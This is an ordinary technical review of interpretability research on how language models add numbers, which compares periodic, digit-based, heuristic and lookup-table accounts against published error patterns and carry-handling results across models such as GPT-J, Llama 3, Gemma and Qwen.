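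Zhou and colleagues don't report these models' accuracies or the number of errors behind each percentage, in either the June 2024 preprint or the published version. The missing error counts matter most for the two figures of 100%. If GPT-4 made 50 errors and all were multiples of ten, we could be 95% confident that the true share of such errors is above 94%. If it made only five, the true share could be as low as 55%. Zhou and colleagues say the closed models add well without worked examples, so these models may have made few errors.

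### GPT-J's wrong numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on 10,000 addition problems, and it got 1,950 (19.5%) wrong. In more than half of those cases, its answer was a number. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% (at least 445) were ten too low, like 98 for 15 + 93, and 27.9% (at least 270) were ten too high, like 118.

These percentages exclude replies that weren't numbers, which could make up almost half of all the mistakes. The periodic account doesn't explain those replies. They may have occurred partly because the prompt included no worked example.

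Errors of exactly ten make up 73.6% of the wrong numbers. This is compatible with the 93% that Zhou and colleagues found for the same model, because their figure also includes errors of 20, 50 and so on. They also used larger numbers and a different prompt.

### The carry test

Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations for the errors of ten. One was that GPT-J fails to carry when it builds the helix for the sum, which on 17 + 25 would give 32 instead of 42. If this were the cause, the last digits of the two numbers should add up to ten or more whenever GPT-J's answer is ten too low.

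Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the carry hypothesis with a chi-squared test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain. Addition problems that require a carry were not significantly more common (at the 5% level) among errors of −10 than among other errors. The researchers conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis.

That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant test can miss a real difference, and they report neither the size of the difference nor a p-value. But we can roughly estimate from the number of errors how large a difference the test could have missed. Two random last digits produce a carry 45% of the time. If the other errors had carries at that rate, a comparison of about 445 errors of −10 with about 530 others would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of nine percentage points.

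If every error of −10 were a dropped carry, all the problems with that error would have a carry. If only one in six were, about 54% of these problems would have a carry, and the test would probably still have detected it. Dropped carries are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of GPT-J's errors, but they could cause a minority of them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark state the condition as "10 or more" in their prediction but as "more than 10" in their result. If they ran the test with the stricter condition, they put problems like 13 + 27 in the wrong group, because 3 and 7 add up to exactly 10 and need a carry. These borderline cases could matter a lot, since *AI-rithmetic* finds that carry mistakes in long sums are often of this kind.

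The test also covers only answers that are too low. A model that carries a 1 when it shouldn't would give answers ten too high, but only in problems without a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report testing whether the +10 errors fit this pattern.

### Period 10 and the downward slope

The other explanation was that GPT-J builds the helix for the sum correctly but makes mistakes when it converts the helix into logits. To examine this step, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the logits, which account for 80% of the total direct effect. Using the logit lens, they found that these neurons typically raise and lower the logits periodically across the possible answers, 0 to 198. A neuron that responds mainly to one period of the sum often affects the logits with the same period.

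Kantamneni and Tegmark then fitted a straight line to the final logits for each problem, subtracted it, and computed the Fourier spectrum of what remained. The strongest period was most often 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer also tend to have high logits. They attribute the greater frequency of −10 errors than +10 errors to the line's usual downward slope. The imbalance is far too large to be chance, with at least 445 errors of −10 and about 270 of +10.

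This explanation is partly circular. When GPT-J answers 98, the logit of 98 is by definition the highest, so pointing to high logits ten below the sum restates the error. The period of 10 is still useful evidence because it shows up across all the problems, about 80% of which GPT-J gets right. This suggests that 98 and 118 have high logits even when the model answers 108, as they do when equal waves are added up. It doesn't explain why GPT-J answers 98 or 118 instead on a particular problem.

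The downward slope in the logits is a plausible reason for the excess of low answers, but the evidence is indirect because a line fitted to 199 logits can slope downward even if the logits near the sum don't. A more direct test would compare the logit ten below the sum with the logit ten above it on every problem.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also use the slope to explain why GPT-J makes more mistakes with large numbers. A straight slope can't explain this by itself, because it gives the answer ten below the sum the same advantage whether the sum is 40 or 140. Either the slope gets steeper as sums grow, or something else makes large sums harder. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B also have more trouble with large numbers, but Kantamneni and Tegmark report the slope only for GPT-J.

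### How many multiples of ten to expect by chance

All the published shares are well above the 10% expected from random numbers. A model that gets one digit wrong is a more realistic comparison, because a model that adds reasonably well is unlikely to produce random numbers.

If a three-digit answer has exactly one wrong digit, and each digit is equally likely to be the wrong one, two thirds of the errors are multiples of ten, because the error is a multiple of ten unless the last digit is wrong. For two-digit answers, the share is one half. About 7% of the problems that Zhou and colleagues generated have sums below 100, so the expected share for their whole set is about 65%.

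The table compares this with other sources of error. The comparison for errors of exactly ten is based on the assumption that a wrong digit is equally likely to be any other possible digit.

| Source of the wrong answer | Multiples of ten | Exactly ten too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | about 10% | 1% or less |
| One random wrong digit, two-digit sum | 50% | about 11% |
| One random wrong digit, three-digit sum | 67% | about 7% |
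| One carry mistake | 100% | 100% if the carry goes into the tens |
| GPT-J, as measured | 93% | 74%, in a separate test |

Phi-2's share of 73% is only slightly above two thirds. Distinguishing the two at the 5% significance level would take more than 200 errors, and nobody has published how many Phi-2 made, so its share is weak evidence for a periodic mechanism. PaLM-2's 87% could be distinguished from two thirds with about 20 errors, and GPT-J's 93% with about a dozen.

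However, two thirds is probably too low a standard, because only the tens and hundreds digits can depend on carries. Any method that works column by column should therefore get the last digit right more often than the others, and could exceed two thirds without any periodic features.

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly ten 74% of the time, so the last digit is still correct. Random wrong digits would rarely produce this difference, so they don't explain most of these errors.

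An imprecise slow wave would produce an answer that is off by 10. So would a carry mistake, though the chi-squared test makes dropped carries an unlikely main cause. Misreading the tens digit of one input by one would also produce this error, but it would happen before the addition, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the conversion to logits.

### The same pattern in a digit-by-digit model

A high share of errors are also multiples of ten in models that don't produce the whole answer at once. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, on 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. It got 3,329 wrong, or 1.04%.

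| Digit | Errors in which it was wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3,328 | almost 100% |
| Tens | 2,203 | 66% |
| Last digit | 537 | 16% |

Gemma got the last digit right in 84% of its wrong answers, so those answers were off by a multiple of ten. This share is higher than Phi-2's and close to PaLM-2's, although Gemma can't produce a three-digit answer in a single step. A model can make errors in this pattern without computing its answer by adding up waves over all the possible sums.

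Gemma got the hundreds digit wrong in all but one of its errors, and in about two thirds of them the tens digit was wrong as well. Random single-digit mistakes would affect the hundreds digit only a third of the time, so Gemma's errors don't look like random single-digit mistakes either. An answer with both digits wrong can still be close to the correct one, since answering 402 instead of 392 is off by only ten. Sun and colleagues give the number of errors in each position but not how far off the answers were, so we can't tell from their counts whether errors of exactly ten are as common in Gemma as in GPT-J.

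### Did the explanation come after the errors?

*Pretrained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports the shares of errors that are multiples of ten near the end, where they appear to support the Fourier analysis. The slides for a talk on the same work present these shares first, as "unusual error patterns", and then give the Fourier analysis.

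A talk may not present research in the order it was done, but neither version includes a prediction made before the team saw the errors, so the error shares are best treated as observations that the periodic account has to fit. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because the team caused such errors by removing the slow waves, though only in GPT-2-XL.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also started with GPT-J's errors and then looked for an explanation. They tested a prediction of their carry hypothesis, and the data did not support it. They did not test their logit-based explanation in a comparable way. One such test would use the logits from half of the problems to predict how often errors of −10, +10 and ±20 occur on the other half.

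### What outputs show about closed models

Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that Fourier features are critical to how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 add, because these closed models make errors similar to those of the open models. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the outputs do little to support it, because a share of 100% is as consistent with a model that sometimes carries wrongly as with one whose slow waves are imprecise.

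Tokenization also complicates the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have three-digit tokens, so they could produce these sums in one step, as GPT-J does. But if PaLM-2 splits numbers into digits, as its predecessor PaLM does, Gemma 2 2B is a better comparison than GPT-J for PaLM-2's 87%.

Outputs can still help rule out explanations. The chi-squared test for carries needs only the problems and the model's answers, so researchers could run it on any closed model that makes enough mistakes. If most answers that were ten too low came from problems with a carry, dropped carries would be a better explanation than a noisy slow wave. If carries made no difference, several explanations would remain, including misread inputs. Carry errors are a serious possibility for recent closed models, since *AI-rithmetic* attributes many of the errors that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make on long sums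 to carries or to misaligned digits.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a breakdown of the errors a newer model with single-token numbers makes when adding two numbers. One reason is that these models make few mistakes on short sums. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that Llama 3 got between 99% and 100% right on each of five sets of three-digit additions with different patterns of carries. Llama 3.1 8B got only about 200 of Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed only GPT-J's errors, although Pythia-6.9B made more errors than GPT-J, about 2,280.

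Harder tasks produce more errors. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 or 100, but such sums give a model more opportunities to go wrong than 15 + 93 does. Feucht and colleagues used patching to make Llama 3.1 8B favour 114 over 14. A newer model can therefore get the size of a number wrong while keeping its last two digits, but in this case the patching caused the error.

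Some current models make similar errors when they count. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count long rows of identical items. Each model whose limit they could determine counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly. Many of the wrong answers were off by a round amount, often close to 100.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond that length, and its last digit stayed correct throughout the tested range. Dai and Fan then changed the answer format to test whether the model drops the hundred while writing the number. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors when the model wrote it in English words, and in 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. Writing out the final answer is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

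These errors also have the correct last digit but the wrong size, though they are only indirect evidence about addition. Counting involves keeping track of a long input, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons in text before it answers, so the mistake could occur in that text. Dai and Fan found no errors of exactly 100 in the other six model configurations that followed the different answer formats.

OLMo 2 1B would be a better candidate for repeating the GPT-J analysis. It got 22.21% of Kadlčík and colleagues' additions wrong, which should provide enough errors to compare their sizes and run the carry test in both directions. Because the model is open, researchers could also check whether the slow waves in its late layers point to its wrong answers.

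## Digit-by-digit and heuristic accounts of the same errors

GPT-J's off-by-ten answers fit the periodic account, but they support it only if other accounts predict something different. Researchers have proposed four main alternatives: models store a separate code for each digit, use separate neurons for each digit, combine many simple rules, or combine a rough estimate with a memorised addition table. Much of the evidence for these comes from Llama 3 models, which also have periodic features, so some of the accounts may describe the same mechanism.

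### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, start from the observation that a model adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. These more likely errors resemble the correct answer in their digits but are not close to it in value. A model that stored the total as a single imprecise quantity would mostly make small errors, as the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch did.

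Llama 3 8B attempted 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which was often not the last. GPT-4o made too few mistakes on short sums to analyse, so it was tested on sums of fifteen numbers. Most of its wrong answers were again off by a multiple of 10.

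Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differ in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model compared positions along a line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 821. Levy and Geva call the errors roughly equal across the digits, though the rate for hundreds is more than twice the rate for tens.

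They propose that the model represents each decimal digit on its own circle. To test this, they trained a probe P for each digit position so that, for an internal state h and a digit d,

P·h ≈ (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

Dividing the angle of P·h by 36° and rounding gives the digit. After training on 1,800 numbers, the probes read every digit correctly for 91% of 200 new numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single digits. These are averages over the layers from 3 onwards. In most other bases accuracy stayed below about 20%, and a single circle for the whole number gave the exact value less than 1% of the time. The embeddings do contain the value, though, since the probe that Kadlčík and colleagues built from many waves recovers nearly every number from them.

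Levy and Geva then intervened on the circles at layer 3 of Llama. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the two directions for one digit and enlarged them 19-fold. A reversal moves a point to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by five, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325.

| Reversed digit | Exactly the intended number | Within about one step of it in that digit |
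|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A linear intervention hit the exact target less than 1% of the time. Near misses in the units are less likely to happen by chance than near misses in the hundreds, because up to a fifth of all numbers below 1,000 lie within 100 of a given target, but only three lie within 1 of it.

The periodic account may explain near misses in the units digit. For example, the possible answers to 108 + 0 can be scored with equally weighted waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. If only the period-10 circle is reversed, the intended answer, 103, scores 1.95, but 104 scores 3.09 because the unchanged parity wave still favours even numbers. The enlargement counteracts this, and 103 outscores 104 once the reversed circle has about seven times the weight of each other wave. If the unreversed waves cause the near misses, most near misses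 should have the same parity as the original number.

If a model represents each digit on a separate circle, and every circle has the same modest noise, a wrong digit will almost always be next to the right one on its circle, and errors will be as common in the units as in the tens. About two thirds of errors on three-digit answers would be multiples of ten, the same share as if the wrong digits were random. Phi-2's share is close to two thirds, but GPT-J's is well above it.

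If digits are represented on a circle, 0 is next to both 1 and 9, so an error of one step in the tens digit of 108 could give 118 or 198. To answer 98, the model would have to get both the hundreds and tens digits wrong.

### Neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Levy and Geva studied how models represent numbers, while Baeumel and colleagues looked for the neurons that add them. They ran 1,000 carry-free additions of three-digit numbers and scored each MLP neuron by how well its activation distinguishes the sums within one column. For example, 154 + 635 and 137 + 611 both have 1 + 6 in the hundreds, so a neuron that handles the hundreds should respond similarly to both.

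To test the resulting groups, they copied the activations of one group from a source problem into a base problem. With 123 + 456 = 579 as the base and 123 + 562 = 685 as the source, copying the units group should change the answer to 575. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number across 200 pairs of additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
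| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The digit groups are only partly separate. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31 of those points, and the number with both the tens and the units digits of the source gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that don't combine digits from the two answers. The groups are also large. About 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of them. By comparison, the set that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B has only 28 neurons.

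Baeumel and colleagues next chose source problems with a carry. They copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The result should be 582 if that group also transmitted the carry, and 572 if it did not. The probability of the answer without the carry rose far more, so they conclude that other parts of the network probably handle carries.

This account implies two kinds of mistake. A faulty digit group produces a wrong digit in its own column, and a failure of the separate carry mechanism makes the answer ten or a hundred off. Carry failures should occur only when the model drops a carry that a column should produce or adds one that isn't there. The carry test on GPT-J makes dropped carries an unlikely main cause of its errors of −10, but GPT-J is not one of the models in which Baeumel and colleagues found digit groups.

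### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, deny that models have a single procedure for addition. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems with numbers up to 300, and argue that the models combine many neurons that each follow a simple rule, or heuristic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to compute the answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, including:

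- **Range**: the neuron responds when an input or the result lies in an interval, such as results from 240 to 270.
- **Modulo**: it responds to a residue, such as inputs that leave 2 on division by 5.
- **Pattern**: it responds to particular digits, such as results that end in 64.

Each neuron raises the correct answer's logit only slightly. To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that match the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and usually fell less on other problems. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that apply to the same problem.

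A bag of rules can easily produce off-by-ten errors. If neuron i has activation hᵢ and adds hᵢ·vᵢ(n) to the logit of n, its neurons separate 108 from 98 by

Σ hᵢ · (vᵢ(108) − vᵢ(98)).

A rule for results ending in 8 supports 98 and 108 equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them. A range rule helps only if its range includes one number but not the other, and about nine in ten ranges of 100 consecutive numbers that contain 108 also contain 98. Narrower ranges and rules for the tens digit help more, but if they respond weakly, 98 and 118 will be the strongest competitors to 108. On this view, range neurons distinguish nearby numbers with the same last digit, as the slow waves do in the Fourier account.

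The heuristic account is less informative about which problems will fail. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but the total amount by which those neurons raised the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. A rule may fail to respond to a problem that it should cover, or may support the answer too weakly.

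This comparison measures only support for the correct answer, but an error also depends on support for the wrong one. Adding up the same neurons' support for the wrong answer would show whether heuristics predict the mistake itself.

In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) also suggest that failures come from the state of the neurons rather than their absence. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a core set of neurons used in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

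The repair shows that the rest of the network can still produce the right answer, but it doesn't identify which rule went wrong. The copied activations come from layers where a linear probe can already read the answer, so they may just supply the finished result.

### A rough estimate and an addition table

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own production models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, and followed how these features influence one another.

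Lindsey and colleagues found two paths in the model for 36 + 59. One path works with approximate sizes. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "a sum near 92". The other path works with final digits. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle step of each path a lookup table, because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits.

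The strongest test comes from a text with no addition sign. A citation of the journal *Polymer* gives the volume number as 36, and Haiku must predict the year, 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 is active here too, because the journal's first volume came out in 1960 and the year is therefore 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, the last digit the table gives for 9 + 9.

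The two paths imply the same two types of error as separate waves for size and residue. If the estimate for 36 + 59 fell below 90, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low. A failed lookup would make the final digit wrong. The estimate already includes the units' contribution, so the model doesn't need to carry, and errors of ten should be no more common in problems with a carry than in problems without one.

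Unlike waves, a lookup table also implies errors tied to particular pairs of digits, because each entry covers one pair. A bad entry for 6 and 9 would affect only the 2% of two-digit additions whose numbers end in those digits, and would affect most of them in the same way.

Lindsey and colleagues traced correct answers, not mistakes, so these are predictions about Haiku's errors that have not yet been confirmed. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are cases where it worked. When they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described carrying a 1, which matches neither path.

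### Where the accounts agree

A circle with a period of 10 is a code for the units digit, so the periodic account and the digit account agree about the last column. They are almost as hard to tell apart in the tens. If a number has tens digit t and units digit u, a wave with a period of 100 puts it at

3.6° · (10t + u) = 36°·t + 3.6°·u,

whereas a circle for the tens digit alone would put it at 36°·t. The difference runs from 0° to 32.4°. A probe can rotate the circle back by 16.2°, which leaves every number within 16.2° of its tens digit's position. The limit for reading the digit correctly is 18°, half the distance between neighbouring digits, so Levy and Geva's probe could read every tens digit from a clean period-100 wave. It could read the hundreds digit from a wave with a period of 1,000 in the same way, though with almost no margin for noise.

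High probe accuracy therefore can't show whether Llama has digit circles or long waves, but the probe's mistakes could. The mistakes should cluster next to the boundaries between tens, at numbers such as 69 and 70, if Llama has long waves, whereas digit circles should make 65 as hard to read as 69.

Some neurons fit both accounts. Baeumel and colleagues examined the highest-scoring neurons in their digit groups and found one in the units group that responds to even results (a modulo rule) and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999 (a range rule). They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of the digit circuits, though they looked at a small sample and judged the patterns by eye.

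The neurons Feucht and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1 8B connect the heuristics to waves. Individually, each neuron looks like a rule about residues, but together they produce the angles of a Clock computation, so the two accounts can describe the same neurons at different scales. Unlike an ideal Clock computation, however, these neurons sometimes treat problems with the same sum differently. One of the two parity neurons responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other responds only when both numbers are even. Unless something else in the network compensates, the model gets less help with parity on 15 + 93, where both numbers are odd, than on 14 + 94.

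### Where their predictions differ

The accounts differ most clearly in the wrong final digits they predict. If the units digit is represented on a single circle, a small error turns an 8 into a 7 or a 9, which changes the parity, and an error of five is the least likely. A faulty table entry could produce any digit, so its errors would preserve parity no more often than chance. Only the periodic account links errors that preserve parity to a failed mod-5 wave, and errors of five to a failed parity wave when no period-10 wave is working. Heuristic neurons could produce any of these patterns, depending on which rules are weak, so none of the patterns would be evidence against the heuristic account.

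Errors confined to one digit mostly don't distinguish the digit accounts from the Fourier ones. If the tens digits of the true sums are evenly spread, an error of exactly ten changes only the tens digit nine times out of ten. The exceptions are errors that cross a hundred, as between 108 and 98. A noisy slow wave would therefore also produce about the 80% that Levy and Geva report.

The carry experiment is better evidence for separate digits. After Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group into the problem with the answer 578, the new last digit was 2. A slow wave that still peaked at 578 would favour 582 (with the carry, 4 away) over 572 (without it, 6 away). Across all such pairs of problems, though, each kind of answer would be closer about 42% of the time, and the rest would be ties. A slow wave should therefore raise both answers about equally on average, but the answer without the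 carry gained far more. This suggests that Llama 3 8B stores something closer to a tens digit than to a smooth estimate of size. However, the copied group is so large that it may also have changed the estimate.

Accounts based on heuristics or lookup tables also predict that errors depend on the inputs. A weak range rule would cause mistakes on one band of numbers, and a bad table entry would cause mistakes on one pair of final digits. GPT-J's accuracy does depend heavily on range. It got 80.5% of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test with numbers below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test with numbers up to 300. However, the prompts differed, and the drop is compatible with the helix account because GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers in a different space. A band of errors with clear edges, such as between 150 and 180, would be much harder to explain with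 waves.

| Account | Errors it implies | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Waves for size and residues | Off by ten, even across a hundred; parity kept if only the mod-5 wave fails | Off-by-ten errors common in several models; parity untested for short additions |
| One circle per digit | One digit off by one, with 9 and 0 as neighbours; units fail as often as tens | Single-digit errors common in Llama 3 8B; 9-to-0 slips untested |
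| Neuron groups per digit | One wrong column, or a carry mistake | Interventions change single digits in three models; ordinary errors untested |
| Bag of heuristics | Errors on inputs whose rules are weak | Slightly weaker support for the right answer in Llama 3 8B's failures; clustering by range untested |
| Rough estimate and addition table | Off by ten, or wrong last digits for particular digit pairs | One swap changed a last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku; ordinary errors untested |

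The answers to Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 problems would be enough to distinguish between two of these accounts in GPT-J. The true sum is between 100 and 109 in 945 of the problems. If GPT-J's errors of −10 were spread evenly, about 40 of them would fall in this group and turn answers like 108 into 98. A slow wave that is slightly off, or a low estimate of size, would produce such errors. Independent digit circles would almost never produce them, and would instead give answers that are 90 too high, such as 198 instead of 108.

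## Carry and parity errors in longer numbers

Dropped carries are unlikely to be the main reason GPT-J's sums are sometimes off by ten, but GPT-J outputs each of those sums as a single token. When an answer takes several tokens, the model has to write the leftmost digits first, even though they can depend on carries from digits further right.

When a model answers 147 + 255 one digit at a time, it has to write the hundreds digit first. The hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer, 402, begins with 4 because of a carry from the tens. The units add up to 12 and carry 1 into the tens, where 4 + 5 + 1 makes 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds. The model has to work out both carries before it writes anything.

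Column addition on paper avoids the problem by starting with the units. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that this order is much easier because the column just written is always enough to determine the next carry. For example, if two digits add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0, the column must have received a carry and passed it on, whereas if the answer digit is 9, there was no carry.

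When a model adds two numbers from the left, whether a column produces a carry depends on the columns further right only if its digits sum to 9. A smaller sum never produces a carry, and a larger one always does. With random digits, one column in ten sums to 9, so the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry into a given column 90% of the time, and the next two are enough 99% of the time.

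### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that language models check only the next column for a carry. The evidence comes mainly from Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which both write numbers one digit at a time. Just before these models wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum, linear probes could often read the tens digit from their internal states, but read the units digit less than 24% of the time in every layer.

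Suppose that the digits in the next column sum to t, and that c is the largest carry this column could itself receive. Under the proposed rule, the model considers two possible carries,

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and picks one at random if they differ. For two numbers, c is 1. In 147 + 293, t is 13 and both expressions give 1, so the model starts correctly with 4. In 147 + 255, t is 9 and the expressions give 0 and 1, so half the time the model starts with 3.

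If the model gets the other digits right, it answers 302, which is off by a multiple of ten, an error that can be explained without a wave. The rule also fits Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues found that its errors almost always include a wrong hundreds digit.

The table shows how often each model wrote the first digit correctly, on 100 sums of each kind.

| Digits in the tens column | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
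|---|---|---|---|
| Sum below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Sum below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Sum above 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Sum of 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Sum of 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The models fail where the rule predicts, but less often than it predicts. In the last two rows they are right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they must have some information about the units.

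The same discrepancy affects the paper's forecast of overall accuracy. The paper predicts that 97.4% of first digits will be right, close to the 97.1% measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral without worked examples. But the forecast treats the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits, the rule would give 95% accuracy, which is lower than Gemma's.

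The carry is harder to determine from the next column to the right when more numbers are added. With k numbers, for k up to ten, the largest possible carry is k − 1, and a random column leaves the carry undetermined with probability (k − 1)/10, or 30% for four numbers. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units. With a worked example in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell from 98% for two numbers to 91% for four and 78% for six.

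Llama 3 8B has three-digit tokens and gets these short sums almost entirely right, but it has the same difficulty at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where the digits sum to 9. Llama's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply on such sums. These models compute all the digits within a token together, which may be why carries matter little for GPT-J but much more for longer answers.

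Carry handling is probably not strictly limited to one column. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a few attention heads in the middle layers that control carries, each handling carries of a different length. They raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38% by intervening while the model was running.

Long chains of carries are not always the hardest case. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares sums with no carry, one isolated carry, a carry through every column, and digits that suggest carries without forming a long chain. Three versions of a model were most accurate on sums with a carry through every column (97% to 100%) and least accurate on sums with the misleading digits (66% to 74%). These figures combine prompts that ask for only the answer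 with prompts that allow written working.

Transformers can look much further ahead. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. All ten attempts produced exact sums at every tested length, up to 30 digits. The procedure still has a finite window, and a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make it fail. Anyone who knows the mechanism can construct such a failure, but ordinary testing would rarely find one, because only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains a run of at least five such columns.

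### A noisy estimate of the carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace the coin toss with a continuous estimate of the carry. They gave 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that no earlier mistake could have caused the error they were studying.

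Their central quantity is the carry potential Φ of a column. Let r₁ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues suppose that the model estimates Φ with a random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the error has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

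P(error | Φ) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the risk of losing a carry, and the second is the risk of adding a false one.

In 256 + 142 = 398, Φ for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. With σ = 0.05, the boundary at 1 is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 standard deviations away. Q(0.4) is about 0.34, so the model would add a false carry about 34% of the time and start its answer with 4. For 147 + 255, Φ is 1.02, and the model would lose the carry equally often. If Φ were 0.5, both boundaries would be ten standard deviations away, and the model would almost never make either error.

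The formula also accounts for the partial success of Mistral and Gemma on columns that sum to 9. With random digits and σ = 0.05, it predicts an average error rate of about 24% when the units produce no carry and about 32% when they do. Mistral was wrong in 14% to 29% of these cases and Gemma in 19% to 23%. The comparison is rough because this σ comes from another model and from sums of three numbers, but the predictions are closer to the observed rates than the 50% error expected from guessing between two digits.

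The formula fails when the potential Φ is near zero. At Φ = 0.01, it gives a 42% risk of losing a carry that doesn't exist. This matters little for sums of three numbers, where such small potentials are rare.

### How well the noise model holds up

As the formula predicts, Qwen3-4B's error rate is highest when Φ is near 1 or 2 and lowest near the midpoints, such as 1.5. The best-fitting curve has σ ≈ 0.05 and explains 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). Wen and colleagues fitted it only to errors in which the digit was one too high or too low. These made up 657 of 705 errors (93%) in a test on the fifth digit of the answer.

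These errors, which Wen and colleagues call "off-by-one", occur in digits before the last. For example, if the hundreds digit is one too high, the whole answer is 100 too high, but the last digit can still be correct.

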